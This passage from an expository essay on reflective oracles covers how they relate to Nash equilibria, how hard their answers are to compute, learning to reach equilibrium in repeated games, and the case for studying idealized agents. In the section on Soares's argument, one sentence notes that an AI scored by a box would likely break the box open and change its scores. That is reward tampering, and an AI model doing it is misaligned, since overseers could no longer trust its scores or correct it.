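(*u*(*W*(1)) − *u*(*W*(0)) + 1) / 2.

*E* returns 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the expected advantage of action 1. The agent queries *O*(*E*, 1/2) once and takes the action the oracle returns. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. *E* then returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. The agent maximizes expected utility exactly when the oracle is reflective on this query. An agent with more than two actions can compare two of them, compare the better one with the next, and so on.

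If several agents of this kind share a world, each agent's *E* runs a simulation that includes the others. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because each simulated agent calls the oracle only once and then stops. In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, and let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. Heads earns player 1 *q* on average and tails earns 1 − *q*, so player 1's program *E*₁ returns 1 with probability (*q* − (1 − *q*) + 1)/2 = *q*. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so *E*₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

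A reflective oracle must therefore make *p* equal to 1 if *q* is above 1/2 and 0 if *q* is below 1/2, which is player 1's best response. It must likewise make *q* player 2's best response to *p*, so *p* and *q* must both be 1/2, which is the game's only equilibrium.

The same is true of every game with two actions per player. Player *i*'s strategy is a best response exactly when *O*(*Eᵢ*, 1/2) is certain to return 1 if action 1 earns more than the other action, and certain to return 0 if it earns less. This is also the condition for the oracle to be reflective on that query. The players' strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all their queries.

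This gives an unusual account of why players randomize. The agent takes the action that the oracle returns, without deciding to mix, and the oracle answers at random because either definite answer would be false.

Conversely, for ordinary payoff tables with rational entries, every Nash equilibrium is what the agents play under some reflective oracle. The proof fixes the oracle's answers to the agents' queries so that they play the given equilibrium, then uses the stronger existence theorem to make the oracle reflective on all other queries. The oracle is also reflective on the agents' queries because the fixed answers form an equilibrium. With three or more players, equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, so a reflective oracle must sometimes answer 1 with an irrational probability.

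In Chicken, for example, there are reflective oracles for each of the three equilibria under which the agents play it. The agents coordinate only because they use the same oracle. If player 1 used an oracle under which player 1 dares, and player 2 used one under which player 2 dares, they would crash. The theorem explains how perfect reasoners can be in equilibrium, but the oracle they share determines which equilibrium they play.

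### From a list of queries to a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also turn queries into games. They start with a finite list of *n* queries, (*M*₁, *p*₁) to (*Mₙ*, *pₙ*). The list must be closed, meaning that the programs on it only make queries that are also on the list, and bounded, meaning that no program makes more than some fixed number *B* of calls. They then define a game in which every player has two actions, 0 and 1, and every equilibrium gives answers that are reflective on the list.

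The game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. Each query has one main player, whose probability of playing 1 will be the oracle's probability of answering 1. The main player for query *i* gets a payoff of *pᵢ* for playing 0, and an expected payoff for playing 1 equal to the probability that *Mᵢ* returns 1, given the oracle's answers. At equilibrium, the main player therefore always plays 1 if that probability is above *pᵢ* and always plays 0 if it is below.

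Each main player has *B* copy players, whose actions answer the programs' calls. The copies play 1 with the same probability as the main player but choose independently, and each has an auxiliary player that keeps the two probabilities equal. The main player's own action can't serve as the answer, because the payoff has to depend on the probability of playing 1 and not on the action played this time. In the liar's case, a main player who played 1 would make *M* return 0 and would earn nothing, while playing 0 earns 0.5. The player would therefore always play 0, which is not a reflective answer. Programs that repeat a query also need several independent answers to it, which the copies provide.

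The liar program makes one call and is the only program on its list, so *n* = *B* = 1 and the game has three players. The payoffs are:

- The main player earns 0.5 by playing 0. By playing 1, the main player earns 1 if the copy plays 0, and nothing otherwise.
- The copy earns 1 for choosing the same action as the auxiliary player, and nothing otherwise.
- The auxiliary player earns 1 by playing 0 when the main player plays 0 and the copy plays 1, or by playing 1 when the main player plays 1 and the copy plays 0. In all other cases the auxiliary player earns nothing.

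If *m*, *c* and *a* are the probabilities that the main, copy and auxiliary players play 1, their expected payoffs are:

| Player | From playing 0 | From playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 | 1 − *c* |
| Copy | 1 − *a* | *a* |
| Auxiliary | (1 − *m*)*c* | *m*(1 − *c*) |

For the auxiliary player, the payoff from 0 minus the payoff from 1 is *c* − *m*. For instance, if *m* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7, the payoffs are 0.28 and 0.18, which differ by 0.1. If *c* were greater than *m* at equilibrium, the auxiliary player would always play 0 and the copy would match it, so *c* would be 0, which can't be greater than *m*. If *c* were less than *m*, both would always play 1, so *c* would be 1, which can't be less than *m*. Therefore *c* = *m*.

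The main player then earns 1 − *m* by playing 1 and 1/2 by playing 0. If *m* were below 1/2, playing 1 would be better and *m* would be 1. If *m* were above 1/2, playing 0 would be better and *m* would be 0. So *m* = 1/2, and the oracle answers the liar's query with 0 or 1 at equal probability. The copy also randomizes evenly, which it is willing to do only if *a* = 1/2.

Daskalakis and colleagues used the same kind of device to encode arithmetic in games, with a mediating player forcing another player's probability to the right value. It can need many players. In Matching Pennies, *E*₁ and *E*₂ each run two simulations, and each simulation calls the oracle once on the opponent's behalf, so *n* = *B* = 2. Turning these two queries back into a game gives ten players.

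For finite lists, Nash's theorem is enough to prove that reflective answers exist, without an infinite-dimensional argument. The construction also allows any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria to find these answers. But it doesn't cover a complete reflective oracle, because a program that picks a query at random from all possible queries can't belong to any finite closed list, and a program that repeats a call until it gets the answer 1 has no limit on its number of calls.

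### How hard the answers are to compute

Fallenstein and colleagues' theorems, combined with what computer scientists have proved about games, imply that computing reflective answers to a finite list of queries is PPAD-hard, though their paper doesn't address how long the computation takes.

A fast way to find reflective answers to certain queries would also be a fast way to find Nash equilibria in any game with many players and two actions each, where each player's payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and depend on only a few others. Each player *i* gets a short program *Eᵢ* that makes the query (*Eⱼ*, 1/2) once for every player *j* who affects *i*. *Eᵢ* treats the answers as those players' actions, looks up player *i*'s payoffs from actions 1 and 0, and returns 1 with probability 1/2 plus half the difference (action 1's payoff minus action 0's). The programs can refer to each other by number, so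 a computer can write them all in polynomial time. Answers are reflective on these queries exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium of the game.

Exact answers may be irrational, so suppose the oracle only has to be right when the program's probability of returning 1 differs from the threshold by more than a tolerance δ. The probability that *Eᵢ* returns 1 differs from 1/2 by half the difference between the player's two payoffs. An oracle with tolerance δ therefore makes every player avoid any action that earns more than 2δ less than the other action. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* proved that finding such strategies is PPAD-hard for any constant 2δ below 1.

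Finding approximate answers is therefore PPAD-hard for every constant δ below 1/2. At δ = 1/2, any answer to these queries is allowed, since no probability differs from 1/2 by more than 1/2. If each player's payoff depends on at most two others, so that each program makes at most two calls, the problem is still PPAD-hard for every δ below 0.3. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) had already proved that finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-complete for some constant error in two-action games where each player interacts with at most three others.

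We could also let the oracle make mistakes, requiring it to answer correctly with probability at least 1 − η only when the program's probability is more than δ from the threshold. A player who could gain more than 2δ by switching actions then chooses the worse action with probability at most η, so no player can gain more than the larger of 2δ and η by changing strategy. Finding an equilibrium with an error below 1/2 is PPAD-hard in these games. Therefore, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms, no fast method can guarantee even a 51 percent chance of being right on each query in such a list, with δ = 0.24, although tossing a coin gives a 50 percent chance.

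The difficulty is that the programs depend on answers about one another. If a program runs quickly and makes no oracle calls, a computer can run it 1,000 times, and the share of runs that return 1 will usually be within 0.05 of the true probability.

In the opposite direction, from queries to games, the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players. Matching Pennies has 8 payoffs, the ten-player game has 10,240, and a list of 100 queries with one call per program gives a game with 300 players and about 6 × 10⁹² payoffs.

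The game often has a much shorter description, though. If every program runs quickly, makes at most a fixed number of calls and tosses only a few coins, each player's payoff depends on only a few other players. Each copy's probability is within ε of its main player's if no player uses an action that earns more than ε less than the other. A program that makes at most *B* calls then returns 1 with a probability within *B*ε of the right value, so the answers meet a tolerance of (*B* + 1)ε. For such lists, finding approximate answers is also in PPAD, and is therefore PPAD-complete.

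Without these restrictions, exact answers can be much harder to compute. For example, a program could pick fifteen of the 150 employees in the committee problem at random and return 1 if they all get along. If a harmonious committee exists, the program returns 1 with a probability of at least 1 in 1.6 × 10²⁰, the number of possible committees. Otherwise, it never returns 1. Answering a query with half that minimum probability as its threshold would therefore reveal whether a harmonious committee exists. Since the program makes no calls, the corresponding game has a single player, who compares the program's probability of returning 1 with the threshold, but computing that probability would also reveal whether such a committee exists.

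Finding exact answers is thus NP-hard, even though they always exist. Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument doesn't rule this out because it applies only to problems whose solutions are easy to check, and checking this answer means finding out whether the committee exists. With a tolerance of 0.01, or even one in a billion, the oracle may give either answer, so the difficulty disappears.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a preliminary forum post, considers an oracle that must be right about every program whose running time and query length stay within some limit. The limit has to apply to a whole chain of calls. Otherwise, each program could give the next a far larger time allowance, since even a huge number takes only a few digits to write, and the oracle would end up answering questions about programs with no time limit. Limiting the whole chain leaves finitely many queries, and the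 post describes the oracle as computable.

It is also very powerful. A program can run a few steps of a long computation and then query the oracle about a program that continues from there. Each program in the chain runs only briefly, but together they can complete an exponentially long computation, provided it needs little memory. Nothing in the chain is random, so every program returns 1 with probability 0 or 1, and a tolerance of 0.4 around the threshold 1/2 makes no difference. This goes beyond the PPAD-complete case because the list of queries would need one for every possible memory state, making it exponentially long.

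## 2015 to 2026: how computable reflective oracles are, and what they are used to prove

If every program on a finite list of queries stops within a known time, exhaustive search finds approximate reflective answers, just as it finds approximate equilibria of finite games. No program can compute a complete reflective oracle, which must also answer questions about programs that never stop, but Leike and colleagues found one that a program can approximate in the limit. They used it to attack the problem, open in game theory since 1993, of how rational players could come to predict each other.

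### Why no reflective oracle is computable

An ordinary program, one that uses neither randomness nor an oracle, may output 1, output 0, output something else, or run forever. Suppose a program *S* could take the code of any such program and return 1 if that program outputs 1, and 0 if it outputs 0. In the other two cases *S* could return either number, but it would still have to stop and return 0 or 1.

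No such *S* exists, for the same reason that no program solves the halting problem. A program *D* could run *S* on *D*'s own code and output the opposite of what *S* returns, so *S* would sort *D* wrongly.

Every reflective oracle does this sorting. When asked whether a program returns 1 with probability above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty if the program outputs 1, and 0 with certainty if it outputs 0. A program that could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3 could tell these cases apart, and so could do what *S* does. Therefore no reflective oracle is computable, even to within 1/3.

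The difficulty in this argument is that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever stop. It arises even though the programs here call no oracle and play no game. The lists of queries in the previous section were PPAD-hard because their programs depended on answers about one another.

Sorting programs is easier than solving the halting problem, because *S* may give any answer for programs that run forever. But that freedom also makes some reflective oracles much harder to compute than others. For a program that never stops, the threshold at which the oracle's answers switch from 1 to 0 can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So for any infinite sequence of binary digits, some reflective oracle has a threshold with those digits. As Wyeth and colleagues point out, some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

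### A search that never announces success

Leike and colleagues proved the surprising result that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program numbers all possible queries and searches for the oracle in stages. At stage *k*, a candidate assigns each of the first *k* queries a probability of returning 1, and each probability must be a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.

The search tests a candidate by running the program in each of these queries for *k* steps, using the candidate to answer oracle calls and leaving a small margin for rounding. If a program has already returned 1 with probability above its threshold, the candidate must answer 1 with probability 1. If it has returned 0 with probability above 1 minus the threshold, the candidate must answer 0 with probability 1. Otherwise, any answer is allowed for now. When a candidate passes, the search adds the next query and refines the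 earlier answers slightly. If no refinement passes, it backtracks.

The liar program returns the opposite of the oracle's answer about it at threshold 1/2. If the program needs ten steps to finish, any answer passes the test for the first nine stages, but only 1/2 passes at the tenth. A search that has been guessing 1 until then can't reach 1/2 by small refinements, so it has to start again with another answer.

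A reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives a candidate that passes at every stage, so the search has an infinite path to find. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and the search's answers converge. Leike and colleagues call their proof constructive, but it relies on the earlier fixed-point theorem to show that a reflective oracle exists. Lipton and colleagues' search for approximate equilibria relies on Nash's theorem in the same way.

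This search is impractical because there are already about 10³⁰ candidates at stage ten, when the programs have run for only ten steps. The lack of an error bound is a deeper problem than the running time. Users know only that nothing has contradicted the current guess so far, and a program that runs for a trillion steps before returning 1 could still overturn it. No program can work out, for every query, a stage after which the guess stays within 1/3 of its final value, because the oracle would then be computable, which it is not.

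A search for an ε-Nash equilibrium can check each candidate and stop when one passes. A search for a reflective oracle can eventually rule out any wrong candidate, but it can never confirm that a candidate is right. Leike and colleagues say their results can be approximated "arbitrarily closely", which is true only in this weaker sense.

Limit-computability also shows that this oracle can't solve the halting problem. With a solution to the halting problem, a program could find out whether the search will ever substantially revise an answer again. It could then compute the oracle's answer about itself, without calling the oracle, and do the opposite. Since the program would not be random, the oracle would have to give a definite answer about it, and that answer would be wrong.

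A limit-computable object is fairly close to computable by the standards of idealized agents. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans the best response. Leike (2016) proved in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI is not limit-computable, although agents within any fixed ε of its performance are. An agent with a suitable reflective oracle can reason about other agents as powerful as itself, yet it is easier to approximate than AIXI. One reason is that the oracle may answer at random when two actions are exactly tied, so the agent never has to detect the tie.

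### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether rational players who don't know each other's strategies learn to play an equilibrium. In their model, the players repeat the same game forever and see every action. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth.

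The grain can be tiny, such as a prior probability of 1/1,000 for the opponent's true strategy. The opponent's moves may then surprise the player more than they would surprise someone who knows that strategy. But the expected total of this extra surprise is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the game lasts, by a general bound used in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). The player's predictions must therefore become nearly right. There is no such guarantee if the prior gives the true strategy zero probability.

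It is hard to give all the players a grain of truth at once, because each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs about the others, whose strategies are best responses to their own beliefs. This requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a higher score in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such class contains the strategies that cooperate until some round *t*, or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. It also includes the strategy that sets no such round and cooperates until someone defects. After a defection, every opponent in this class defects forever, so the best response is to defect too. Before that,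 the best response is to cooperate until the opponent seems too likely to defect soon. A strategy that does both is in the class, so the class contains the best responses to all beliefs about which of its strategies the opponent is using.

Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, puts some best responses outside the class. If we add those responses, the players' beliefs must cover them, which changes the best responses again.

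Larger classes have other problems. The class of all strategies is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. The class of computable strategies is countable, but a best response to beliefs about all of them is usually not computable. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent typically has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

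### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that in many repeated games, including Matching Pennies, no class of strategies has all of the following properties. Wyeth and colleagues summarize them this way:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
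- Purity: for every randomizing strategy, the class has a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has an approximate best response within the class.

Matching Pennies shows why these conflict. Suppose player 1, who wants the coins to match, uses a deterministic strategy. By symmetry, the class should contain an opponent that works out player 1's next move and shows the other side, so player 1 loses every round. But player 1 must learn to predict this opponent, and once player 1 can do so, losing every round is not a best response. With purity, a similar argument applies to players who randomize.

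Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that programs can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. This class lacks purity. List all programs as *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on. One strategy in the class asks the oracle in round *t* what *T*ₜ would do at that point and then does the opposite. If *T*ₜ is deterministic, this strategy certainly differs from it in round *t*. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none of them can match this one in every round.

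Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a different objection in 2001. They changed each payoff by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. After the change, this has probability zero, so the players don't randomize. If they learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other's next move, but only one can win. So with probability one, they fail to learn to predict each other and don't reach equilibrium.

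Wyeth and colleagues give two replies. The first is that their class covers only countably many games, so it can't include every real-valued change to the payoffs. This is correct, but it concedes that a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution falls outside the theory with probability one, since programs can generate only countably many payoffs.

The second reply is that a player's beliefs cover all programs, including some that never stop, and the oracle assigns predictions to those programs. This gives it enough influence over the beliefs to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. Similarly, the oracle randomizes on the liar program because no definite answer would be consistent. This is an odd basis for rational play, because the players' indifference depends on what the oracle assigns to computations that have no result.

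### Learning in known and unknown games

The oracle-computable class has the fixed-point property that the grain of truth problem requires, because it contains both a mixture that gives positive weight to every strategy in the class and best responses to such beliefs. The mixture is in the class because a program with the oracle can estimate any other program's probabilities by binary search. The best responses are in the class because a program can estimate the value of each action and query the oracle about which is higher. The class also contains every computable strategy.

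Wyeth and colleagues can therefore apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In any computable game repeated forever, if the players know the game and hold priors of this kind, there is almost surely a time after which their play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if the players care almost only about the current round, they end up choosing heads and tails about equally often. Nobody told them to randomize, and a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response, but the class does not generally include it. (The 2016 paper had suggested this result, without a full proof, and had said that the players must know the others are Bayesian. The 2025 paper drops that requirement.)

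The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes. Babichenko and Rubinstein's communication bound should apply here, because it holds no matter how much the players can compute. If it does, even players with a reflective oracle could not learn quickly in some games with many actions.

Bayesian reasoning can fail when players don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 in Matching Pennies repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds. Both could do better, but each has a prior under which changing strategy will very likely bring zero reward forever. Neither ever experiments, so they don't discover the mistake, even though both priors give the truth a positive probability.

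Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. How long a draw lasts depends on how much the player discounts the future. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first seven rounds hold just over half of the total weight, so a player who wants to cover half keeps each draw for seven rounds. The algorithm covers a growing share of the weight over time, so later draws last longer.

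The player keeps exploring because the draw sometimes selects unlikely environments. Leike and colleagues proved that if every player uses this method, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. The result holds in any computable game, including one that goes on forever without repeating, and the players need not know at the start that anyone else exists. With the right oracle, their strategies are also limit-computable.

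Learners reach a weaker equilibrium than fully informed players can. When all players know the game and one another's strategies, there are oracle-computable strategies that are best responses in every possible situation, even those that never arise. Learners can't achieve this because they get no evidence about situations they never enter.

### One oracle for everyone

All these theorems require the players to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. People probably model each other as having similar computing power, and any mutual simulation has to stop somewhere, but a reflective oracle is only one way to describe where it stops. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that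 uses its own oracle to predict itself.

Meulemans and colleagues built a theory around that last case. Their "embedded" agents, unlike agents in the usual models, are part of the world they make predictions about. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. It can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

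Suppose two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Let *r* be the probability one copy assigns to the other making the same choice. Its expected score is 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from defecting, so cooperating is better if *r* is above 5/7. But in the only Nash equilibrium both defect, because defecting gives a higher score whatever the other does. Meulemans and colleagues therefore defined subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice relates to the others'. They proved that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate equilibria of this kind.

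The agents don't have to be told that they are alike, because a prior that favors shorter programs also tends to favor universes with similar agents, where one description can serve for several of them.

Meulemans and colleagues provide the grain of truth with either a reflective oracle or a new oracle that answers questions only about the agents' common prediction model. With the new oracle, programs that never stop don't affect the predictions, which removes the arbitrary element in the reply to Foster and Young. But all agents must have the same prior, and each can make only a limited number of oracle calls per action, so none can plan exactly over an infinite future. Agents still converge if they look further ahead and reduce their errors over time, but they may not if they always plan the same number of steps, even with a grain of truth. Requiring agents to share a prior as well as an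 oracle strengthens the assumption that troubled Wyeth and colleagues. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open whether their oracle is unique for a given prior.

### Which equilibrium the oracle chooses

Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" of the players' beliefs about each other. Economists have long looked for reasons to expect one equilibrium rather than another. With a reflective oracle, the selection is part of the players' definition before the game starts, and it has no such reason behind it. In Chicken, player 1 dares under one reflective oracle, but player 2 dares under another. In Leike and colleagues' search, the outcome can depend on the order in which the program tries answers.

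Scott Garrabrant and collaborators proposed a less arbitrary choice in 2017. Their "cooperative oracles" are reflective oracles chosen to be roughly Pareto optimal for the programs that use them, meaning that no other reflective oracle would be better for some and worse for none. Suppose two programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma each match the other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability is consistent, so a reflective oracle could have them both always defect, but a cooperative oracle has them both always cooperate.

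This helps only if the programs' behavior depends on which reflective oracle is used. Agents that maximize their own payoff in a single Prisoner's Dilemma defect under every reflective oracle. Pareto optimality also often doesn't single out one equilibrium. In Nash's 1951 example, it eliminates only the equilibrium in which both players lose on average, which leaves two. In Chicken, it eliminates none of the three. Good equilibria can be harder to find than arbitrary ones, as Gilboa and Zemel showed for equilibria that give both players at least a given payoff.

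### Oracles with correlated answers

In 2017 Taylor proposed another variant, a correlated version of reflective oracles. An ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently. In the correlated version, the answers to different players' queries may depend on one another, as a mediator's recommendations do. Each answer must be correct given that the oracle gave it. In Chicken, such an oracle could replace the mediator and keep the players from crashing.

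We can also mix correlated oracles freely, but not ordinary ones. If we average the answers of an oracle under which only player 1 dares and one under which only player 2 dares, each player dares independently with probability 1/2, and they crash a quarter of the time. The average isn't reflective, because swerving against such an opponent is worth 4 and daring only 3.5, so the oracle would have to tell both players to swerve. A correlated oracle can toss one coin for both players to choose which of the two oracles to follow, and neither player would want to disobey.

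Finding reflective answers to the lists of queries that encode games with many players is PPAD-hard. Correlated answers to the players' own queries are easier to compute, because they only have to form a correlated equilibrium of the game, which Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method finds in polynomial time.

The advantage is less secure for programs that ask about themselves. In Fallenstein and colleagues' three-player game for the liar's query, the main player's action is the oracle's answer, and the copy's action is the answer that the liar itself receives. Suppose a mediator recommends one of four combinations of actions with equal probability:

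| Main player | Copy | Auxiliary player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

No player gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. But the main player plays 1 a quarter of the time and the copy plays it half the time, so the oracle would answer the same query differently depending on which player asked. Ruling this out requires an extra condition in the definition, and it is not clear that the fast method still works with that condition.

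A complete correlated oracle is no more computable than an ordinary one. Correlation removes the difficulty of mutual dependence, but the oracle must still answer 1 about programs that output 1 and 0 about programs that output 0, including programs that call no oracle. No program can do this, because the programs it is asked about may never stop.

### Predictors with limited resources

Vanessa Kosoy's forum post *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems* (2015) instead limits the players' computing power from the start. (CDT is causal decision theory, which rates an action by the effects it would cause.) The players have models of one another, and each estimates the value of its actions with an "optimal predictor", which is roughly an algorithm whose average error is almost as small as that of any other algorithm with similar resources.

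Suppose a payoff depends on whether the larger prime factor of a 600-digit number, the product of two large random primes, ends in 7. The answer is definite, but a player with limited time can't find it. Primes of this size end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so a good predictor would presumably assign this a probability of 1/4. A player who acts on that estimate may not choose the action that is best in hindsight, but no rival with the same resources could reliably do better.

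Kosoy proved that when players use bounded predictors and choose the action with the highest predicted value, the result is a bounded analogue of an approximate Nash equilibrium. No player could gain more than a small amount by switching to another strategy that its resources allow, and this amount shrinks toward zero as resources grow. A similar theorem covers players who randomize, choosing better actions more often. The predictors are bounded counterparts of reflective oracles, since they have to predict players who also use predictors.

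Proving that a predictor exists is again easier than constructing one. Some of the existence theorems give the predictors "advice", extra information that depends on the size of the problem. These theorems guarantee that useful advice exists but don't provide a fast way to compute it.

A commenter on the post thought this might be a better tool than reflective oracles, because any new complications would reflect real difficulties that the oracles hide. The commenter also raised a question that the hardness results had left open: if no fast algorithm finds even approximate equilibria in general games, what should we expect extremely rational players to do? The commenter guessed that players would approach equilibrium only once their resources were exponential in the size of the game.

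Kosoy replied that the theorems don't cover this, because they keep the number of strategies fixed while the players' resources grow. The hard computation in them is working out the payoffs, as in the prime factor example, not finding an equilibrium among many actions. Kosoy also pointed out that two players don't need exponential resources, since Lipton and colleagues' algorithm finds approximate equilibria in much less time.

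Rubinstein proved in 2016 that this algorithm is close to the best possible, if the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD holds. Two players with enough time to run it could compute an approximate equilibrium, though they would still have to settle on the same one. The commenter's question remains open for players with less time.

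## The argument from precedent applied to theories of idealized agents

Fallenstein and colleagues defended the perfect reasoner by comparing it with idealizations that economists and statisticians already use. Nash equilibrium is one of these, and economists kept it despite strong evidence that no practical method finds equilibria in general. This suggests an argument from precedent. Nobody seems to have set it out at length in print, so the version here is a reconstruction:

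1. Nash's theorem kept much of its value after computer scientists showed that equilibria are probably intractable.
2. Existence theorems about idealized agents resemble Nash's theorem.
3. Therefore, intractability alone does not make existence theorems about idealized agents worthless.

Taken literally, the conclusion is only that an existence theorem can have value even when nobody can efficiently find the object. Nash's theorem is enough to show this, because some of its uses don't require anybody to find an equilibrium. This holds whether or not games resemble idealized agents. Nash's theorem is therefore a sufficient reply to anyone who dismisses reflective oracles only because nobody can compute them, since that objection assumes such existence theorems are always worthless.

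But this reply is modest, since a theorem can also be worthless because its assumptions never hold or because nobody has a use for it. People who cite a famous precedent usually want to conclude that the new theory is probably valuable too. That conclusion depends on the new theory resembling the precedent, so every relevant difference between them weakens it.

The counterexample is also an imperfect match, because Nash equilibria are only intractable, while a complete reflective oracle is uncomputable. Brouwer's theorem is a closer precedent, since mathematicians kept using it after learning in the 1960s that some computable functions from a square to itself have no computable fixed point. It is still imperfect, because even for those functions a program can find points that the function moves by less than any chosen distance, whereas no program can compute a reflective oracle's answers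 even to within 1/3.

### Solving the problem with unlimited computing power

Researchers who study idealized agents usually defend their work instead by arguing that people should first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, and only then look for a practical method. Nate Soares made this case in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor also worked.

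Soares's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that a person was hiding inside. Poe also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no move in chess does.

In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play chess perfectly. It would examine every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards. The same method solves a simpler game in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one or two counters can win at once. A player facing three loses, because either move leaves the opponent with one or two. A player facing four or five can win by leaving three. Chess is also finite, since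 a game ends in a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, but it has far too many positions for any computer to search.

Shannon therefore described a practical substitute, which looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, for instance by counting pieces. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later. Programmers first needed several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. Once a program has found that one move guarantees a draw, it can reject another move as soon as it finds a reply that wins for the opponent, without examining any other replies.

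According to Soares, someone who understood chess only as well as Poe did was not ready to write a practical chess program. He thinks AI researchers are in a similar position, because even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody would know what program to write to make as much diamond as possible.

Researchers know how to solve a related problem, in which an indestructible box presents questions and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about how the box works, discard those that don't fit the evidence, and give more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It would then choose the answers with the highest expected score. This is roughly a bounded version of AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner. If the box can be broken, though, the highest-scoring plan is probably to open it and change the scores. Making diamond is even harder, because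 the program has to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and these hypotheses only predict observations.

Soares adds that nobody needs to run the ideal algorithm. Deep Blue never searched the whole game tree, but its designers knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate.

The chess example fits some idealized agents better than others. Shannon's method is a program that a large enough computer could run, whereas no computer could run a complete reflective oracle. Some researchers who work with idealized agents therefore accept only those that are limits of ordinary algorithms, so that more computing power gives better approximations. Leike and colleagues' oracle barely meets this standard, because nobody can tell how good the approximation is at any stage.

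An idealization can also remove the difficulty it was supposed to explain. Suppose researchers want to know how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself, and they assume the agent can simulate the successor exactly. The agent then has to be larger than its successor, which rules out the case they wanted to study. Another mistake is to put the difficulty into an undefined term, such as "the value of all effects on the agent's own hardware".

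Reflective oracles avoid the first mistake, because equally powerful agents do predict each other. They come closer to the second, because their definition, though precise, doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play, and game theorists had hoped to explain that too.

### Objections to Soares

A commenter on the post, whom Soares addressed as Jacob, argued that more computing power could make a problem harder. An agent that can simulate the distant future must decide how much it values a huge variety of outcomes. Children, by contrast, start with a small model of the world and simple wants, and extend both together. Jacob also compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers choose among many approximations with different tradeoffs and no choice is the right one. To simulate an infinite universe, for example, they would want an algorithm whose running time doesn't depend on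 the universe's size. Asking how to compute the whole universe could distract them from finding one.

Soares replied that extra computing power can't make a problem harder, because you can leave it unused. He also said he wasn't looking for exact answers, since even AIXI never identifies its environment exactly. To show that theory can improve on ad hoc methods, he pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied large collections of hand-written rules to databases of logical statements. Their designers could have concluded that nothing better was possible in an uncertain world. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and these models replaced a whole class of ad hoc methods.

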